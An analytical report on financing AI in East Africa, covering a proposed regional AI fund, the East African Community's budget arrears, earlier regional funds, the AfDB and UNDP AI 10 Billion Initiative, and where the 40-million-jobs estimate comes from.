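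One research paper presented at the conference describes a project at this stage. Geoffrey Odokonyero and colleagues built a system that recommends seed varieties for vertical farms, where crops grow indoors in stacked layers. They tested it for 18 months at three farms in Uganda and reported that, compared with a fixed choice of seeds, productivity rose by an average of 31% and waste of water and nutrients fell by 40%. They also argued that the system could expand to large commercial networks. The results are encouraging, but they cover only production at three sites, and an investor would also want to know how many farms would pay for the system and how much. More money could fund a larger trial, but it would not guarantee that farmers would buy the system.

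The testimony also comes largely from people who run, study or finance AI projects and would gain from a new fund. It supports the view that a shortage of money is one of several obstacles, but does not establish that this is the main one.

Defenders of the fund can fairly reply that it could pay for the market research, contracts and management help that turn a trial into a business, since the ministers promised to "develop" bankable projects as well as finance them. This is a recognised use of blended finance, but it would require grants, and money spent on preparing projects is no longer available to absorb losses.

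### Whether public money brings in private investors

The East African Business Council (2026), the region's business lobby, gave the clearest account in Kigali of what investors want. Its director, Ahmed Farah, told the Digital Leaders Forum that a bankable AI project has to meet four conditions:

- it solves a real problem that someone can measure
- it has a paying customer or a committed budget
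- it operates under predictable policy and regulation
- it can grow across several markets

First-loss capital supplies none of these. It reduces other investors' losses when a project fails for lack of customers, but it does not prevent the failure. Farah's own list of remedies included "anchor demand", a large and reliable buyer, often a government, whose orders make an investment worthwhile. Idriss asked for the same thing. If they are right, a government contract could do more to attract private money than a government contribution to the fund.

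The best-known estimate of how much private money public investment attracts in poor countries comes from *Blended Finance in the Poorest Countries* (2019), by Samantha Attridge and Lars Engen of ODI, a London think tank. It compared the sums that development banks and similar public institutions had invested with the private money they had mobilised. It estimated that each dollar from these institutions mobilised an average of 75 cents of private money in developing countries, but only 37 cents in low-income countries. Every current Partner State except Kenya was in the low-income group at the time.

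The invented fund above has a dollar of private money for each public dollar, which is much more optimistic than 37 cents. At 37 cents, its $50 million of public money would attract $18.5 million from private investors, and attracting the full $50 million would take about $135 million of public money.

Ratios like this can overstate or understate how much private money a public contribution attracts. They count private money that arrived alongside public money, and some of it might have come anyway, in which case even 37 cents is too high. But the estimate covers all kinds of investment by these institutions, much of it on ordinary commercial terms. A fund that takes the first losses might attract more because it offers investors more protection. Its defenders can also argue that the early deals in a new market are always the hardest, and that a few successes would give later investors a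 record to judge. This is plausible, but it means that the public contributors should expect to pay for most of the fund at the start.

Other funders have promised large sums for African AI since the idea of a regional fund emerged, which complicates the claim that investors are staying away. The United Arab Emirates is backing a $1 billion initiative to help African countries use AI in education, agriculture and infrastructure (Njaaga, *UAE commits $1 billion to AI projects in Africa*). In November 2026, the Nairobi International Financial Centre, which the Kenyan government set up to attract investment, announced plans for a $500 million fund for Kenyan businesses, with about half intended for technology and AI start-ups (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya's Financial Centre Plans $500m Fund*).

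These are a pledge and a plan, and neither shows that private investors have put money into East African AI companies. But the Kenyan fund already has a target size and an institution behind it, and if it opens, it would compete with the regional fund for the same companies and probably for some of the same investors.

### The prizes and the student challenge

The money innovators received in Kigali came as prizes. EASTECO and its partners awarded $10,000 each to 16 enterprises, $160,000 in total, along with mentoring, help developing their businesses and introductions to other firms, according to Agaba. *EAC leaders convene 4th Science, Technology and Innovation Conference*, a Kenyan government page on eac.go.ke, describes the prizes as seed grants "of up to $10,000", so some winners may have received less. The hypothetical $100 million fund would be 625 times as large as the total prize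 money.

The awards were part of COYWA, a programme for enterprises led by women and young people, and most of the winners had little to do with AI. Sibomana and colleagues list the AI application of each of the 16 winning projects, and 13 are marked "Not explicit". These include a fruit juice, a rice-planting machine, quick-cooking beans and bags made by refugees in Kenya's Kakuma camp. A Rwandan company that uses insects to process waste is marked "not AI", and a Somali solar company has monitoring systems labelled "AI-lite" in the proceedings. Only Helton Eco-Threads of Uganda clearly uses AI, to grade materials.

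Nkurunziza nevertheless described the award winners as young innovators who had developed AI solutions, an understandable mistake at an AI conference. The winners did not need to use AI, since the judges were looking for relevance to the region, originality, room for growth and potential to create jobs. The $160,000 therefore does not count as East African spending on AI.

The AI4EAC Innovation Challenge, the student contest, was about AI from beginning to end. It ran with support from German and Japanese development agencies, UNESCO and Zindi, a platform for data-science competitions. About a quarter of those who registered, 986 people, reached the final weekend. They worked with real data on four problems:

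- warning of an approaching shortage of cash
- predicting climate and health risks
- matching people's skills to careers
- detecting when bean plants are flowering, the only task for advanced entrants

The prizes included $30,000, internships and technical support, according to Agaba. In August 2026 the Community and the German government launched a second edition, according to *EAC and Germany Launch Second AI4EAC Challenge Targeting 20,000 East Africans* (Whitehead, 2026). It aims to reach 20,000 people, about five times as many as registered for the first, and adds a track on responding to Ebola.

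Both schemes give small awards that winners don't repay, and a fund could not simply make these awards larger. A student who wins a contest with the most accurate model has no company for a fund to invest in. The COYWA winners have companies, but few of them would qualify for an AI fund. The regional fund is meant to serve businesses between these two groups, with a working AI product and some customers.

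### Whether one fund would do better than eight

At the Digital Leaders Forum, presenters argued that regional projects attract investors more easily than isolated national ones. Participants recommended choosing a few flagship projects in fields such as agriculture, health and trade. Farah similarly asked the Community to present itself to investors as one integrated market.

The reasoning is sound for some projects. Farah's examples of losses that AI might reduce were port delays, leaking water systems and food that spoils after harvest. Port delays are a regional problem, because Uganda, Rwanda and Burundi have no coast and depend on ports in Kenya and Tanzania. A system that moved cargo faster could have customers in several countries from the start. But a leaking water network belongs to one utility in one city, so a company selling a system to reduce leaks would have to persuade each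 utility separately.

A regional fund would not by itself create a regional market either. The presenters added that regional projects need compatible regulation, strong institutions and clear ownership. Regulation still differs between Partner States, so a company backed by the fund could face eight sets of rules. Two decades of pressure from traders have not removed these barriers. The supporters' best reply is that investors with stakes in several countries might add to that pressure.

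The eight governments would also have to decide how to divide the money, and the two contests in Kigali point to a conflict. The 16 COYWA awards went to two enterprises from each Partner State. Judges ranking all the entries on merit would be very unlikely to produce such an even split, so the organisers probably reserved two places for each country.

The student challenge turned out very differently. Its four competitions awarded 12 first, second and third places in total. Kenyan entrants took six and Rwandan entrants four, leaving one each for Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Five of the 12 went to students at Carnegie Mellon University's campus in Rwanda. The organisers spread recognition more widely by also naming a top entrant for each of seven member countries, all but South Sudan.

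Student results are only a rough guide to where investable companies are, but a fund that chose purely on commercial promise, as private investors would want, could easily end up just as concentrated. Governments that had paid in and received nothing would object, and another session of the conference had already urged that no Partner State be left behind. The fund could share out grants for training and project preparation among all eight countries while choosing its investments on merit. The ministers would have to agree on this division before asking anyone to contribute.

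## Whether the Community and its partners can pay for the fund

The Community could not pay for a large AI fund out of its present budget. Four of its eight members owed it almost $79 million in May 2026, and it had already postponed activities and ended staff contracts for lack of money. As of 5 December 2026, no government, donor, bank or company appears to have publicly pledged anything to the regional fund. A smaller fund is possible if a bank runs it and donors provide the first money, because the fund would not have to wait for members to pay their dues.

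### How the Community raises its budget

The Partner States are supposed to provide $62.77 million (57%) of the $110.9 million budget for 2026/27 and donors $46.10 million (42%), with reserves and other income covering the rest, according to the regional assembly, EALA (2026). A year earlier, the Community expected donors to provide about 38%.

More than half of the money goes to the Secretariat. IUCEA gets $9.3 million and EASTECO $2.7 million. The hypothetical fund described earlier would have $20 million of first-loss capital, more than seven times EASTECO's budget for the year.

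EASTECO also received $644,428 from a supplementary budget for 2025/26 to promote innovation, digital skills and businesses run by women and young people. Donors supplied nearly 88% of that budget. The assembly's budget committee warned that this dependence on donors conflicted with the Community's goal of self-reliance, according to EALA. The committee also objected that some institutions had asked for approval only after carrying out activities.

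Article 132(4) of the treaty provides for equal contributions from the Partner States, plus donations and any other sources the Council chooses. Burundi therefore owed as much as Kenya. In November 2023 the heads of state agreed to split only 65% of the total equally and to assess the other 35%, according to allAfrica's *EAC Heads of State Adopt Bloc's Sustainable Financing*. They do not seem to have applied this formula, because every government still owed the same $7 million for 2025/26. In March 2026 they agreed to split half the total equally and assess the other half, starting on 1 July.

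Under the new formula, each government pays $3.5 million plus an amount based on its average GDP per head over five years, according to Zawya's *New East African Community funding formula unveiled as default hits 80mln*. This second part ranges from about $1 million for Burundi to $8.1 million for Kenya. *Tanzania clears EAC contributions* (Said, 2026) mentions only GDP, but GDP per head fits the figures better because Rwanda pays the same as Uganda, whose economy is several times larger.

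The eight amounts add up to about $56 million. (Zawya gives a total of $112 million, apparently by counting the sum twice.) The assembly's figure for Partner States is about $7 million higher. In earlier years, education and fisheries ministries made separate payments to IUCEA and the regional fisheries body, which may explain the difference.

### Who has paid and who has not

The figures in the table's second column come from an internal status report dated 18 May 2026, published in Burundi Times' *EAC's newest members at 0% payment as outstanding contributions hit $80 million*. The other figures come from Zawya.

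| Partner State | Share of 2025/26 dues paid | Total owed, May 2026 | Dues for 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 100% | None | $11.6m |
| Tanzania | 100% | None | $8.2m |
| Uganda | 97% | $0.05m | $7.3m |
| Rwanda | 87% | $0.9m | $7.3m |
| Burundi | 54% | $18.9m | $4.5m |
| Somalia | 0% | $10m | $5.8m |
| South Sudan | 0% | $21m | $5.2m |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 0% | $29m | $5.9m |

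The two sources agree that the debts totalled about $80 million, though they differ slightly on individual debts. Burundi Times, for example, puts the Congolese debt at $27.7 million. With six weeks of the financial year left, the Community had collected $30.69 million of the $56 million due, or 55%.

This was down from the $89.4 million that the Partner States owed on 31 January, according to The Citizen's *Kenyan President calls for emergency EAC summit*. Rwanda, Burundi and Uganda account for nearly all of the fall, so some governments pay late. The three newest members had paid nothing for the year.

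The Democratic Republic of the Congo has paid very little since it joined in 2022. The New Times' *What's next for EAC defaulters* reported that it had paid nothing, but Polity's *East African Community's expansion has triggered financial troubles* (2026) reports that it paid 14% of its dues for 2024/25, which would be roughly $1 million. Its government told the other members that it was spending its money on security in the east of the country. Somalia promised to pay half of its 2025/26 share before July. A South Sudanese member of the regional assembly warned that South Sudan's debt could reach about $24 million if the government did not pay its annual contributions (Atem, *South Sudan's EAC debt could rise to 24 million dollars, lawmaker warns*, 2026).

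War and poverty explain some of this. The new formula helps the four largest debtors, but it lowers their dues by only $1.1 million to $2.5 million each, and a government that paid nothing when it owed $7 million may well not pay $5.9 million either. Polity's analysis suggests that some members are ambivalent about belonging to the Community. Professor Kagwanja made a similar point in The Citizen's *Reforms rekindle optimism for East African integration*, saying that the problem was political commitment and had never been the formula.

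The heads of state also offered to cancel half of each member's arrears if it paid the other half within two years of 7 March 2026, according to SONNA. Zawya reports that the offer would cancel $36.7 million and excludes dues for 2025/26. That implies about $73 million of eligible debt, well above the $54.66 million that Burundi Times reports for earlier years, so the amount cancelled may be smaller. The Community would need much of any money this raises for activities it has already put off.

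Tanzania had paid its 2026/27 dues in full by late August, according to Said. On 3 October the speakers of the region's parliaments agreed to press their governments and finance ministries to pay, according to The Citizen's *EAC speakers agree to engage governments on unpaid contributions*. allAfrica reported that the Council of Ministers had financial matters on its agenda in November, but there is no report of a new decision on arrears.

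### What the shortage has stopped

The Community was already short of money in 2025. EALA's *Official Report of the Proceedings of the East African Legislative Assembly* (2025) records a speaker telling the assembly that April that the Community's organs and institutions had postponed every activity that depended on members' contributions. In September, more than 40 staff lost their contracts because there was no money for their salaries, according to New Vision's *EAC ministers approve phased recruitment to strengthen community institutions* (2026).

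Kenya's President Ruto told the March Summit that late and missing payments were hampering development projects and undermining the Community's credibility (*Statement by His Excellency Hon. William Samoei Ruto*, 2026). By June, several large infrastructure projects that the Community supports had stopped or slowed, according to Africa Intelligence's *EAC financial crisis jeopardises major infrastructure projects* (2026).

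The region's health ministers pledged a joint response to Ebola at the start of June but did not have the money for it, as Africa Confidential's *East African Community* reported. Less than two weeks later, the EAC announced a €5 million partnership with Germany to fight outbreaks. If governments were this slow to pay for an emergency, they will probably be slower to pay for AI start-ups.

In August a Tanzanian member of parliament said that members of the regional assembly had reportedly gone six months without their pay and allowances. Kiva (2026) reported in *EALA MPs to be paid by their respective home countries* that the heads of state had already endorsed a plan for each country to pay its own assembly members, to relieve the central budget.

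The Council of Ministers lifted the recruitment freeze when it met in Mombasa on 18–21 August 2026. It approved a phased plan and told the Secretariat to advertise 69 priority posts without further delay, according to the EAC. This suggests some recovery, but the ministers said the aim was to keep operations running, and filling essential jobs does not mean there is money for new projects. In October, Africa Intelligence's *New wave of turmoil paralyses East African Community* (2026) still described the organisation as burdened by debt and unable to shore up its finances.

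### Two earlier funds

The Community has tried to create two shared funds before. One was to be a development fund for the whole region, with money from governments, donors and companies. The other was to pool donors' grants.

| | Development Fund | Partnership Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Founding decision | Process began in November 2003; Council ordered a study in August 2005 | Established on 15 September 2006 |
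| Money promised | No published figure | About $63m budgeted, 2006/07 to 2014/15 |
| Money paid | None reported | $47m to $48m over the same years |
| Outcome | Apparently never opened | Paid for regional programmes; donor money later declined |

The Development Fund was planned as a separate legal entity under the finance ministers that would invest in infrastructure, industry, energy, farming and information technology, according to the EAC's *Development Fund*. Projects would have to be regional in character and have some capital of their own. The Council decided that the East African Development Bank (EADB), a regional lender based in Kampala, should host the fund, and a Sectoral Council ordered a bill to establish it.

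The EAC's undated account ends with the Secretariat still drafting the bill and discussing a management contract with the bank. The EAC's 2020/21 annual report includes the fund in its list of abbreviations, but there is no sign that the fund ever opened. The EAC does not explain the delay. The most likely reason is that no government or donor had committed a sum. Ministers could keep ordering studies and drafts at little cost, and with no money waiting to be used, the delay itself would not have been expensive.

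The Partnership Fund had donors from the start. Eleven, including Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union, joined it under signed agreements, according to the EAC's *Partnership Fund*. They paid for work on the customs union, the common market and the planned single currency. The donors paid 37% of the budgeted amount in the first year, nearly all of it in 2010/11 and 60% in 2014/15. Over nine years they paid about three-quarters, a far better record than the Development Fund's.

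In 2017 Liberat Mfumukeko, then Secretary General, told donors that their contributions to the Community's budget had started falling in 2015/16 and had dropped significantly the next year, according to TradeMark Africa's *EAC Places Donor Funds Under Tight Control* (2017). He announced a new manager for the Partnership Fund and stronger financial controls, which suggests that donors were worried about how the Community handled their money.

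The Community also underspent its budget in 2017/18, using only $66.9 million of $115.1 million, or 58%, according to EALA's *Accounts Report 2018* (2020). Donor funding recovered somewhat that year, from $14 million to $17.75 million. It is unclear what happened to the Partnership Fund after that.

### Who else could pay

Germany is the most obvious candidate to help pay for the fund. According to the EAC, Mfumukeko said around 2018 that Germany had contributed €286.5 million to the Community in total, more than the American aid agency USAID ($237.8 million) or the European Union (€65 million). The US government closed USAID in 2025, which has probably made Germany more important.

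German money for AI comes through GIZ and has so far gone to training and the AI Alliance's projects. Norman Schraepel of GIZ Rwanda told the Kigali conference that AI was "not a technology fix" and that the region had to build skills, according to EAC Germany. There was no report of a German offer to pay for a regional fund.

Putting money into the regional fund would also be a different kind of commitment for Germany. GIZ runs projects and trains people, while Germany usually makes loans and takes stakes in investment funds through KfW, its state development bank. Germany could therefore keep supporting the Alliance for years without contributing to the fund.

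Among development banks, the EADB has come closest to showing how a regional fund could work. In May 2026 it announced a $13 million fund for businesses led by women and young people across East Africa, according to allAfrica's *Eadb Announces $13mn Fund for Youth and Women*. The bank made a pre-tax profit of $16.9 million in 2025, up 51% in a year. It could probably manage an AI fund of a similar size, but not the $100 million fund in the earlier example without a lot of outside money. The bank has long had only four of the eight Partner States as members (Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda), so a fund for all eight might need special terms.

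The African Development Bank is much larger, and Mfumukeko named it as one of the Community's main contributors, but it does not appear to have offered the regional fund any money.

National governments could contribute directly, outside their annual dues. Kenya and Tanzania have the best payment records, but Kenya's dues have just risen by 67%. Both would want to know why they should pay for an AI fund while other governments leave their dues unpaid. Governments with good payment records might prefer to back their own companies.

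Companies are more likely to invest in particular projects, or to join after someone else has agreed to take the first losses, than to provide the first money. None has publicly offered to provide it. Agaba named no contributor in April, and none has been named since.

### Whether unpaid dues will sink the fund

The first reason to think the fund will never operate is that Partner States are behind on their dues. If they added $20 million of first-loss capital to their dues in a single year, their total bill would rise by about 36%. If they paid the extra at the same rate as they had paid their 2025/26 dues by mid-May, the fund would receive $11 million, mostly from governments that were already paying. The Development Fund shows how long such a plan can be delayed, and the AI fund has no named contributor either.

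Supporters can reply that the fund need not draw on the Community's budget. A bank could hold the money in a separate account, donors could provide the first contribution, and the manager could start investing while members still owed their dues. The Partnership Fund gives this some support, since donors paid tens of millions of dollars into it under their own agreements. The Community also has a way to create special funds. The Council has adopted a recommendation to set up a fund for peace work, and in 2022 the heads of state directed that one be set up to support the peace process in eastern Congo, according to the EAC.

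The Development Fund had almost the same design, which weakens this reply. It was also meant to be a separate entity, with a bank as host and donors among its contributors. A separate account protects money from the Community's cash shortage only after someone has contributed it. The EADB could announce its own fund because it had an income and did not need eight governments to agree.

If donors paid for the fund, they would want a say in choosing projects and might limit their money to training, health or particular countries. The Partner States would then own the fund in name, while donors largely decided what it did. Some governments may accept this as better than having no fund.

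For now the sceptics have the stronger case, because the supporters have shown only that a fund could work without members' dues. A signed contribution agreement with a sum and a payment date would change that, especially if the Council also appointed a manager. Money for the fund in the national budgets due in June 2027 would change it too. If governments paid their old arrears, that would be weaker evidence, but it would show that they were willing to pay for regional projects. The waiver gives them until 7 March 2028, and the next conference is due that month. Another study or draft bill should count for very little, since the Development Fund had both.

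## The AI 10 Billion Initiative and what it means to mobilise money

By December 2026 the AI 10 Billion Initiative had a target, a list of areas to finance and a plan for its first countries, but apparently no money of its own. Neither the African Development Bank nor UNDP appears to have announced an approved sum or a financed project under the Initiative's name. The target is $10 billion, which the two organisations hope governments, development banks, companies and charities will together put into AI in Africa by 2035.

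### What the Initiative would pay for

In February, the partners published slightly different lists of areas to fund. UNDP named AI start-ups, core data infrastructure, regional data embassies, and technical support for AI policies and hubs. (A data embassy is a data centre in one country that stores another government's records, usually under that government's laws.) The Bank's list, in the copy on eTrade for all, included skills but not data embassies. Start-ups would first get money to test an idea, and later loans or investment in exchange for shares. The partners did not say what form funding for the other areas would take.

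The Bank says its 2025 report *Africa's AI Productivity Gain* guides the Initiative. The report lists five things AI depends on (data, computing power, skills, trust and capital) and divides the years to 2035 into three phases: "ignition" until 2027, "consolidation" until 2031, and "scale" after that.

The design became more definite in October, when a UNDP delegation spent three days at the Bank's headquarters in Abidjan. According to UNDP (2026), the Initiative will work in three stages in each country:

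- an analysis of where AI could raise productivity
- the selection and preparation of public and private projects until they are ready for financing
- an investment platform where governments, investors and regional economic communities meet

UNDP says the work would eventually provide services such as spoken advice for farmers in their own languages, credit tools for market traders and decision support for staff in primary health facilities. It will begin in five countries, which the partners did not name, and extend to twenty by the end of 2027.

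The third stage could give the East African Community a seat on the platform, because the African Union recognises the Community as one of its eight regional economic communities. Neither the Bank nor UNDP has publicly offered the Community a seat.

| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | $1 billion a year over the next decade |
| Jobs | Up to 40 million (Bank) or 45 million (UNDP) | 25 million |
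| Where | Across Africa | Five countries, then twenty by the end of 2027 |
| Outside funders named | None | None |

The jobs figure fell by more than a third while the money stayed the same. In October, eight months into the Bank's ten-month roadshow, the partners were still inviting governments, development banks, investors and charities to join. They did not identify the private partners, a governing board, a fund manager or a legal entity to hold the money in either announcement. An investor who wanted to contribute would probably have to negotiate with the Bank or UNDP project by project.

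### UNDP's AI Hub

Of the two sponsors, the Bank is to contribute financing, evidence and its ties with governments, and UNDP is to contribute its country offices and the technical staff of the AI Hub for Sustainable Development.

Italy's industry ministry and UNDP jointly lead the Hub. When it opened in 2025, it had 14 partner countries in Africa, including Kenya and Tanzania, according to UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025). The Embassy of Italy in Kenya now lists 18, and the four additions include Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Burundi, Somalia, South Sudan and Uganda are not on the list.

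The Hub mostly connects people. Its Compute Accelerator gives companies with a working AI product six months of mentoring, cloud credits and introductions abroad. A second programme introduces African builders of data centres to governments and lenders, including the Bank and Italy's state lender, Cassa Depositi e Prestiti. Cyber4Africa helps start-ups with security.

In June 2026 the Hub's companies and European partners signed seven partnerships in Bologna, according to UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026). One was with an Italian agricultural institute that will check a crop-disease system against its own research. Three were between African organisations. UNDP did not report a sum of money for any of the seven.

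The embassy credits the Hub with engaging more than 1,000 innovators and providing over $3 million worth of computing. This helps the companies involved, but $3 million is only 0.03% of $10 billion, so the Hub's record is weak evidence of whether its sponsors can raise the larger sum.

### Mobilised, pledged, committed and disbursed

Headlines about development money often treat four quite different words as if they meant the same thing.

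| Term | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| To be mobilised | Someone hopes to bring in money, their own and other people's | Nobody offers any |
| Pledged | A named payer has publicly promised a sum | The payer delays or drops the promise without breaking a contract |
| Committed | The payer has approved the sum or signed an agreement to pay it | The project misses its conditions and the payer cancels |
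| Disbursed | The money has reached the recipient | The recipient spends it badly |

A grant to UNDP shows the difference between the last two. In August 2026 the Gates Foundation committed $2 million to UNDP for 23 months of work on digital systems that support trade across African borders, according to the foundation's *United Nations Development Programme* (2026). The foundation lists this as a "committed amount". UNDP may not have received all of it, since funders often pay a grant of this length in instalments.

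Large funds are harder to follow because several true figures can describe the same fund. Africa50, an infrastructure investor owned mainly by African governments, manages a fund that prepares green infrastructure projects. ATC News' *African Development Bank Group commits 40 million* reports that the Bank committed $40 million, that all investors, including the Bank, had committed $118 million by the first close (the point at which a fund has enough signed money to start work), and that the target was $400 million. Adding these figures together would give $558 million, but investors had committed only $118 million.

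### How banks count private money, and how they can count it twice

When a development bank reports money it *has* mobilised, it usually means private money that went into a project alongside its own. The large multilateral banks, including the African Development Bank, share a method for reporting this money and divide it into two kinds.

Direct mobilisation is private money that a development bank actively brought in, for example by arranging a loan from a group of commercial lenders for a fee. The bank needs evidence of its role, such as a contract. Indirect mobilisation is private money in the same project that no development bank arranged, including what the project's own backers invest. The indirect figure is much easier to inflate, because a company might have invested the same amount without the bank.

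The banks count private money when investors commit it, so some of the money they report as mobilised may never arrive. Their method has rules for how to divide credit for the private money when two of them finance the same project. But those rules cover only the banks' joint statistics, and everyone else involved can announce the same project separately.

Suppose a data centre costs $30 million. UNDP pays for a feasibility study, and then the Bank lends $10 million, the government pays $5 million and a company invests $15 million. The Bank can report $10 million lent and $15 million mobilised. UNDP can say it helped prepare a $30 million investment, and the government can announce a $30 million AI project. All of these claims would be true, but they would add up to $85 million.

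The same money can also be counted more than once over time. A donor might pledge a sum at one summit, sign an agreement for it at the next and pay it a year later, announcing it each time. Or a sponsor might relabel an existing project as part of a new programme.

The AI 10 Billion Initiative is at particular risk of relabelling existing money because of how its sponsors now describe it. In October UNDP wrote of "orchestrating" $1 billion a year, and argued that the capital AI needs "already exists" among governments, development banks and private investors but lacks a shared focus. The African Development Bank still used the stronger word "mobilisant" ("mobilising") in allAfrica's *La Banque africaine de développement et le PNUD accélèrent l'initiative* (2026).

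If the sponsors counted every AI project that governments and investors in the chosen countries paid for, they could reach $1 billion a year without raising any money beyond what would have been spent anyway. Steering existing money towards better projects can be useful too, but it is different from raising $10 billion, and the sponsors have not said which they will measure.

### What $10 billion by 2035 comes to

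The target works out at about $1 billion a year from all sources. (The two announcements do not quite match, since a decade that starts in October 2026 ends in late 2036. Reaching $10 billion by the end of 2035 would take about $1.1 billion a year from 2027.)

If $1 billion a year were spread evenly over the Bank's 54 African member states, each would get $18.5 million. The eight Partner States would together get about $148 million a year, more than the Community's entire budget. If the money went only to the first twenty countries, each would get $50 million. These would be large sums for training, software and start-ups, but they would cover little of the cost of building data centres. A report that the AI Hub's partners presented in 2025 put Africa's investment gap in computing alone at $30 billion, three times the Initiative's entire target.

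Public funders would probably have to provide more than half of the money. Attridge and Engen found that each public dollar mobilised an average of 75 cents of private money in developing countries and 37 cents in low-income countries. At those rates, raising a total of $1 billion a year would take about $570 million or $730 million of public money, respectively. AI may attract private investors more easily than roads or water do, so the public share could be smaller. Still, the sponsors would need several hundred million public dollars every year, and they have not said who will provide them.

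### What the Bank and UNDP have approved

The Bank's approvals are usually easy to identify. For instance, allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group Approves $144 Million to Bolster Niger's Energy* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the board approved $144.34 million in loans to Niger for energy and the private sector. Of this, $123.72 million came from the African Development Fund, the Bank Group's source of cheap loans for poorer members. Meeting the public share of the AI target would take four or five approvals of that size a year. As of 5 December 2026, none has been reported for the Initiative.

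The closest thing to a financed project is in Sierra Leone. In November the Bank announced a $750,000 grant to study whether the country could host a data embassy for West African governments, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Backs Sierra Leone's Bid to Host Regional Data Embassy* (2026). Regional data embassies were on UNDP's list in February, so the study fits the Initiative well, but it is unclear whether the sponsors count it. The money comes from a trust fund for cooperation between Korea and Africa, so even here the Bank is not using its own capital. The grant covers only the study, and building the embassy would require separate funding.

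The sponsors have done more on programmes that need little capital. In September the Bank, the AI Hub, Google and the learning platform Apolitical launched free AI training for African public officials, according to allAfrica's *UNGA81* (2026). UNDP had started an accelerator in June to help African countries build digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for uses such as identity and payments (UNDP, 2026). In October it mentioned the accelerator alongside the Initiative but did not say that one was part of the other.

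A development bank can easily take more than a year to prepare a large loan, so the lack of approvals after eight or ten months is weak evidence that the Initiative will fail. It is, however, a good reason not to describe the $10 billion as a fund yet.

### Three other promises

The same test gives mixed results for other sums that funders and governments have announced for African AI.

| Announcement | Who would pay | Stage | Known to have been paid by late 2026 |
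|---|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund, $60 billion | Governments, companies and charities, with no shares agreed | To be mobilised | Nothing |
| Emirati AI for Development, $1 billion | The United Arab Emirates | Pledged | No published figure |
| Harmonic Fund, €50 million | Harmonic Innovation Group and its investors | Announced as an initial "envelope" | No published figure |

The Africa AI Fund is the largest and the least certain. If the 54 signatories of the April 2025 Africa Declaration funded it equally, each would owe about $1.1 billion, ten times the Community's annual budget. No signatory appears to have announced a contribution, and there is no sign that the fund has a manager or has opened.

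The Emirati programme is a sixtieth of the size but much more credible, because one rich government has promised the money and does not need anyone else to agree. ITEdgeNews' *AI for sustainable development* dates the programme's launch to December 2025. A year later, there is still no public list of projects with amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $1 billion the Emirates has committed to projects. It is also unclear how much will be grants and how much will be loans that African governments must repay.

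The Harmonic Fund is the smallest of the three and has a single company behind it. At the Nairobi forum, the company signed partnership agreements with Chestify AI, which reads chest X-rays, and the Africa Compute Fund, both from the AI Hub. UNDP did not report an investment in either. The fund's €50 million is described as an "envelope", which normally means the amount a manager plans to invest, and the company has not said how much of it investors have committed.

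The Africa50 fund was more transparent than all of these, even though it had reached less than a third of its target. Its manager and the total of its investors' signed commitments were public.

### Whether large targets help

Supporters of large targets can point to a real coordination problem. A company will not build a data centre without reliable power and customers, a power company will not add capacity for a data centre that may never open, and customers will not plan around computing that does not yet exist. Each might go ahead if it expected the others to. A respected bank can create that expectation by announcing a prominent target, which also signals to finance ministries that the subject matters. The Bank has reason to want attention because it warned in November that Africa was gaining little from the worldwide boom in AI investment, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Africa Is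 Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*.

But a target coordinates investors only if they believe it, and several competing targets are harder to believe than one. *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Akinwumi Adesina, who led the Bank until 2025, proposed another $10 billion AI fund in November 2026 as the anchor for a wider $50 billion. Together, this fund, the Africa AI Fund and the AI 10 Billion Initiative seek $80 billion, much of it from the same governments, development banks and investors.

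The words "up to" cause a second problem, because the sponsors could raise $200 million and still keep their promise. The promise may also harm East Africa, because ministers who believe $10 billion is on its way have less reason to argue with their finance ministries over a modest regional fund of their own.

The best-known target of this kind is rich countries' 2009 promise to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that kept the official count, found that they first reached the goal in 2022, two years late, with $115.9 billion. Oxfam objected that much of this was loans counted at full value, and estimated its real worth at no more than $35 billion.

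The promise did put pressure on governments, largely because it came with a yearly figure and someone published the total. Without the published total, Oxfam would have had much less to dispute. The AI 10 Billion Initiative now also has a yearly figure. The Bank and UNDP could make it far more useful by publishing, from the first year, how much each party has signed for and how much has been paid.

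## Where the figure of 40 million jobs comes from

The figure of 40 million jobs comes from *Africa's AI Productivity Gain* (2025), an African Development Bank study that forecasts 35 to 40 million extra jobs by 2035 if AI spreads through the whole African economy. In February 2026 the Bank made the top of that range the target for a single programme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which would have to create each job for $250 to meet it. Employment programmes that researchers have evaluated usually cost thousands of dollars for each extra job.

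The consultancy Bazara Tech carried out the study under a digital working group of the G20, the forum of large economies. The study is dated June 2025, but the Bank announced it to the press only on 13 December, so it is the "December 2025" report that Agaba cited in an article on the Kigali declaration. The study predates both the declaration and the Initiative, and it does not estimate the effect of either.

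### How the study arrives at $1 trillion

The study compares two scenarios for Africa in 2035. In the first, infrastructure, trade and services improve steadily and the continent's output reaches $4.23 trillion. In the second, AI also spreads widely and output reaches $5.23 trillion, which is 24% more. The difference is the $1 trillion reported in the headlines.

That is a very large effect. The African Development Bank's *Africa’s Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2025), the press release of December, equates $1 trillion with nearly a third of Africa's current output, which puts current output at a little over $3 trillion. AI would then have to supply almost half of all growth until 2035. (Alayande and colleagues, in *AI Strategies and the Informal Economy*, give its share of growth as nearly one-fifth, but one-fifth is its share of total output in 2035.)

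Bazara Tech appears to have started with a worldwide gain and given Africa a share of it. The study has three scenarios. In "status quo drift", pilot projects multiply but never grow, and Africa captures about 1% of the "global AI dividend", or $250 billion. In "full flywheel activation", everything goes right and Africa captures 4%, or $1 trillion. Both figures imply a worldwide gain of $25 trillion, and African Leadership Magazine's *AI and Africa* gives almost the same total. The third scenario, fragmentation, falls between these two. According to the study, the gain shrinks if only eight or ten countries become ready for AI.

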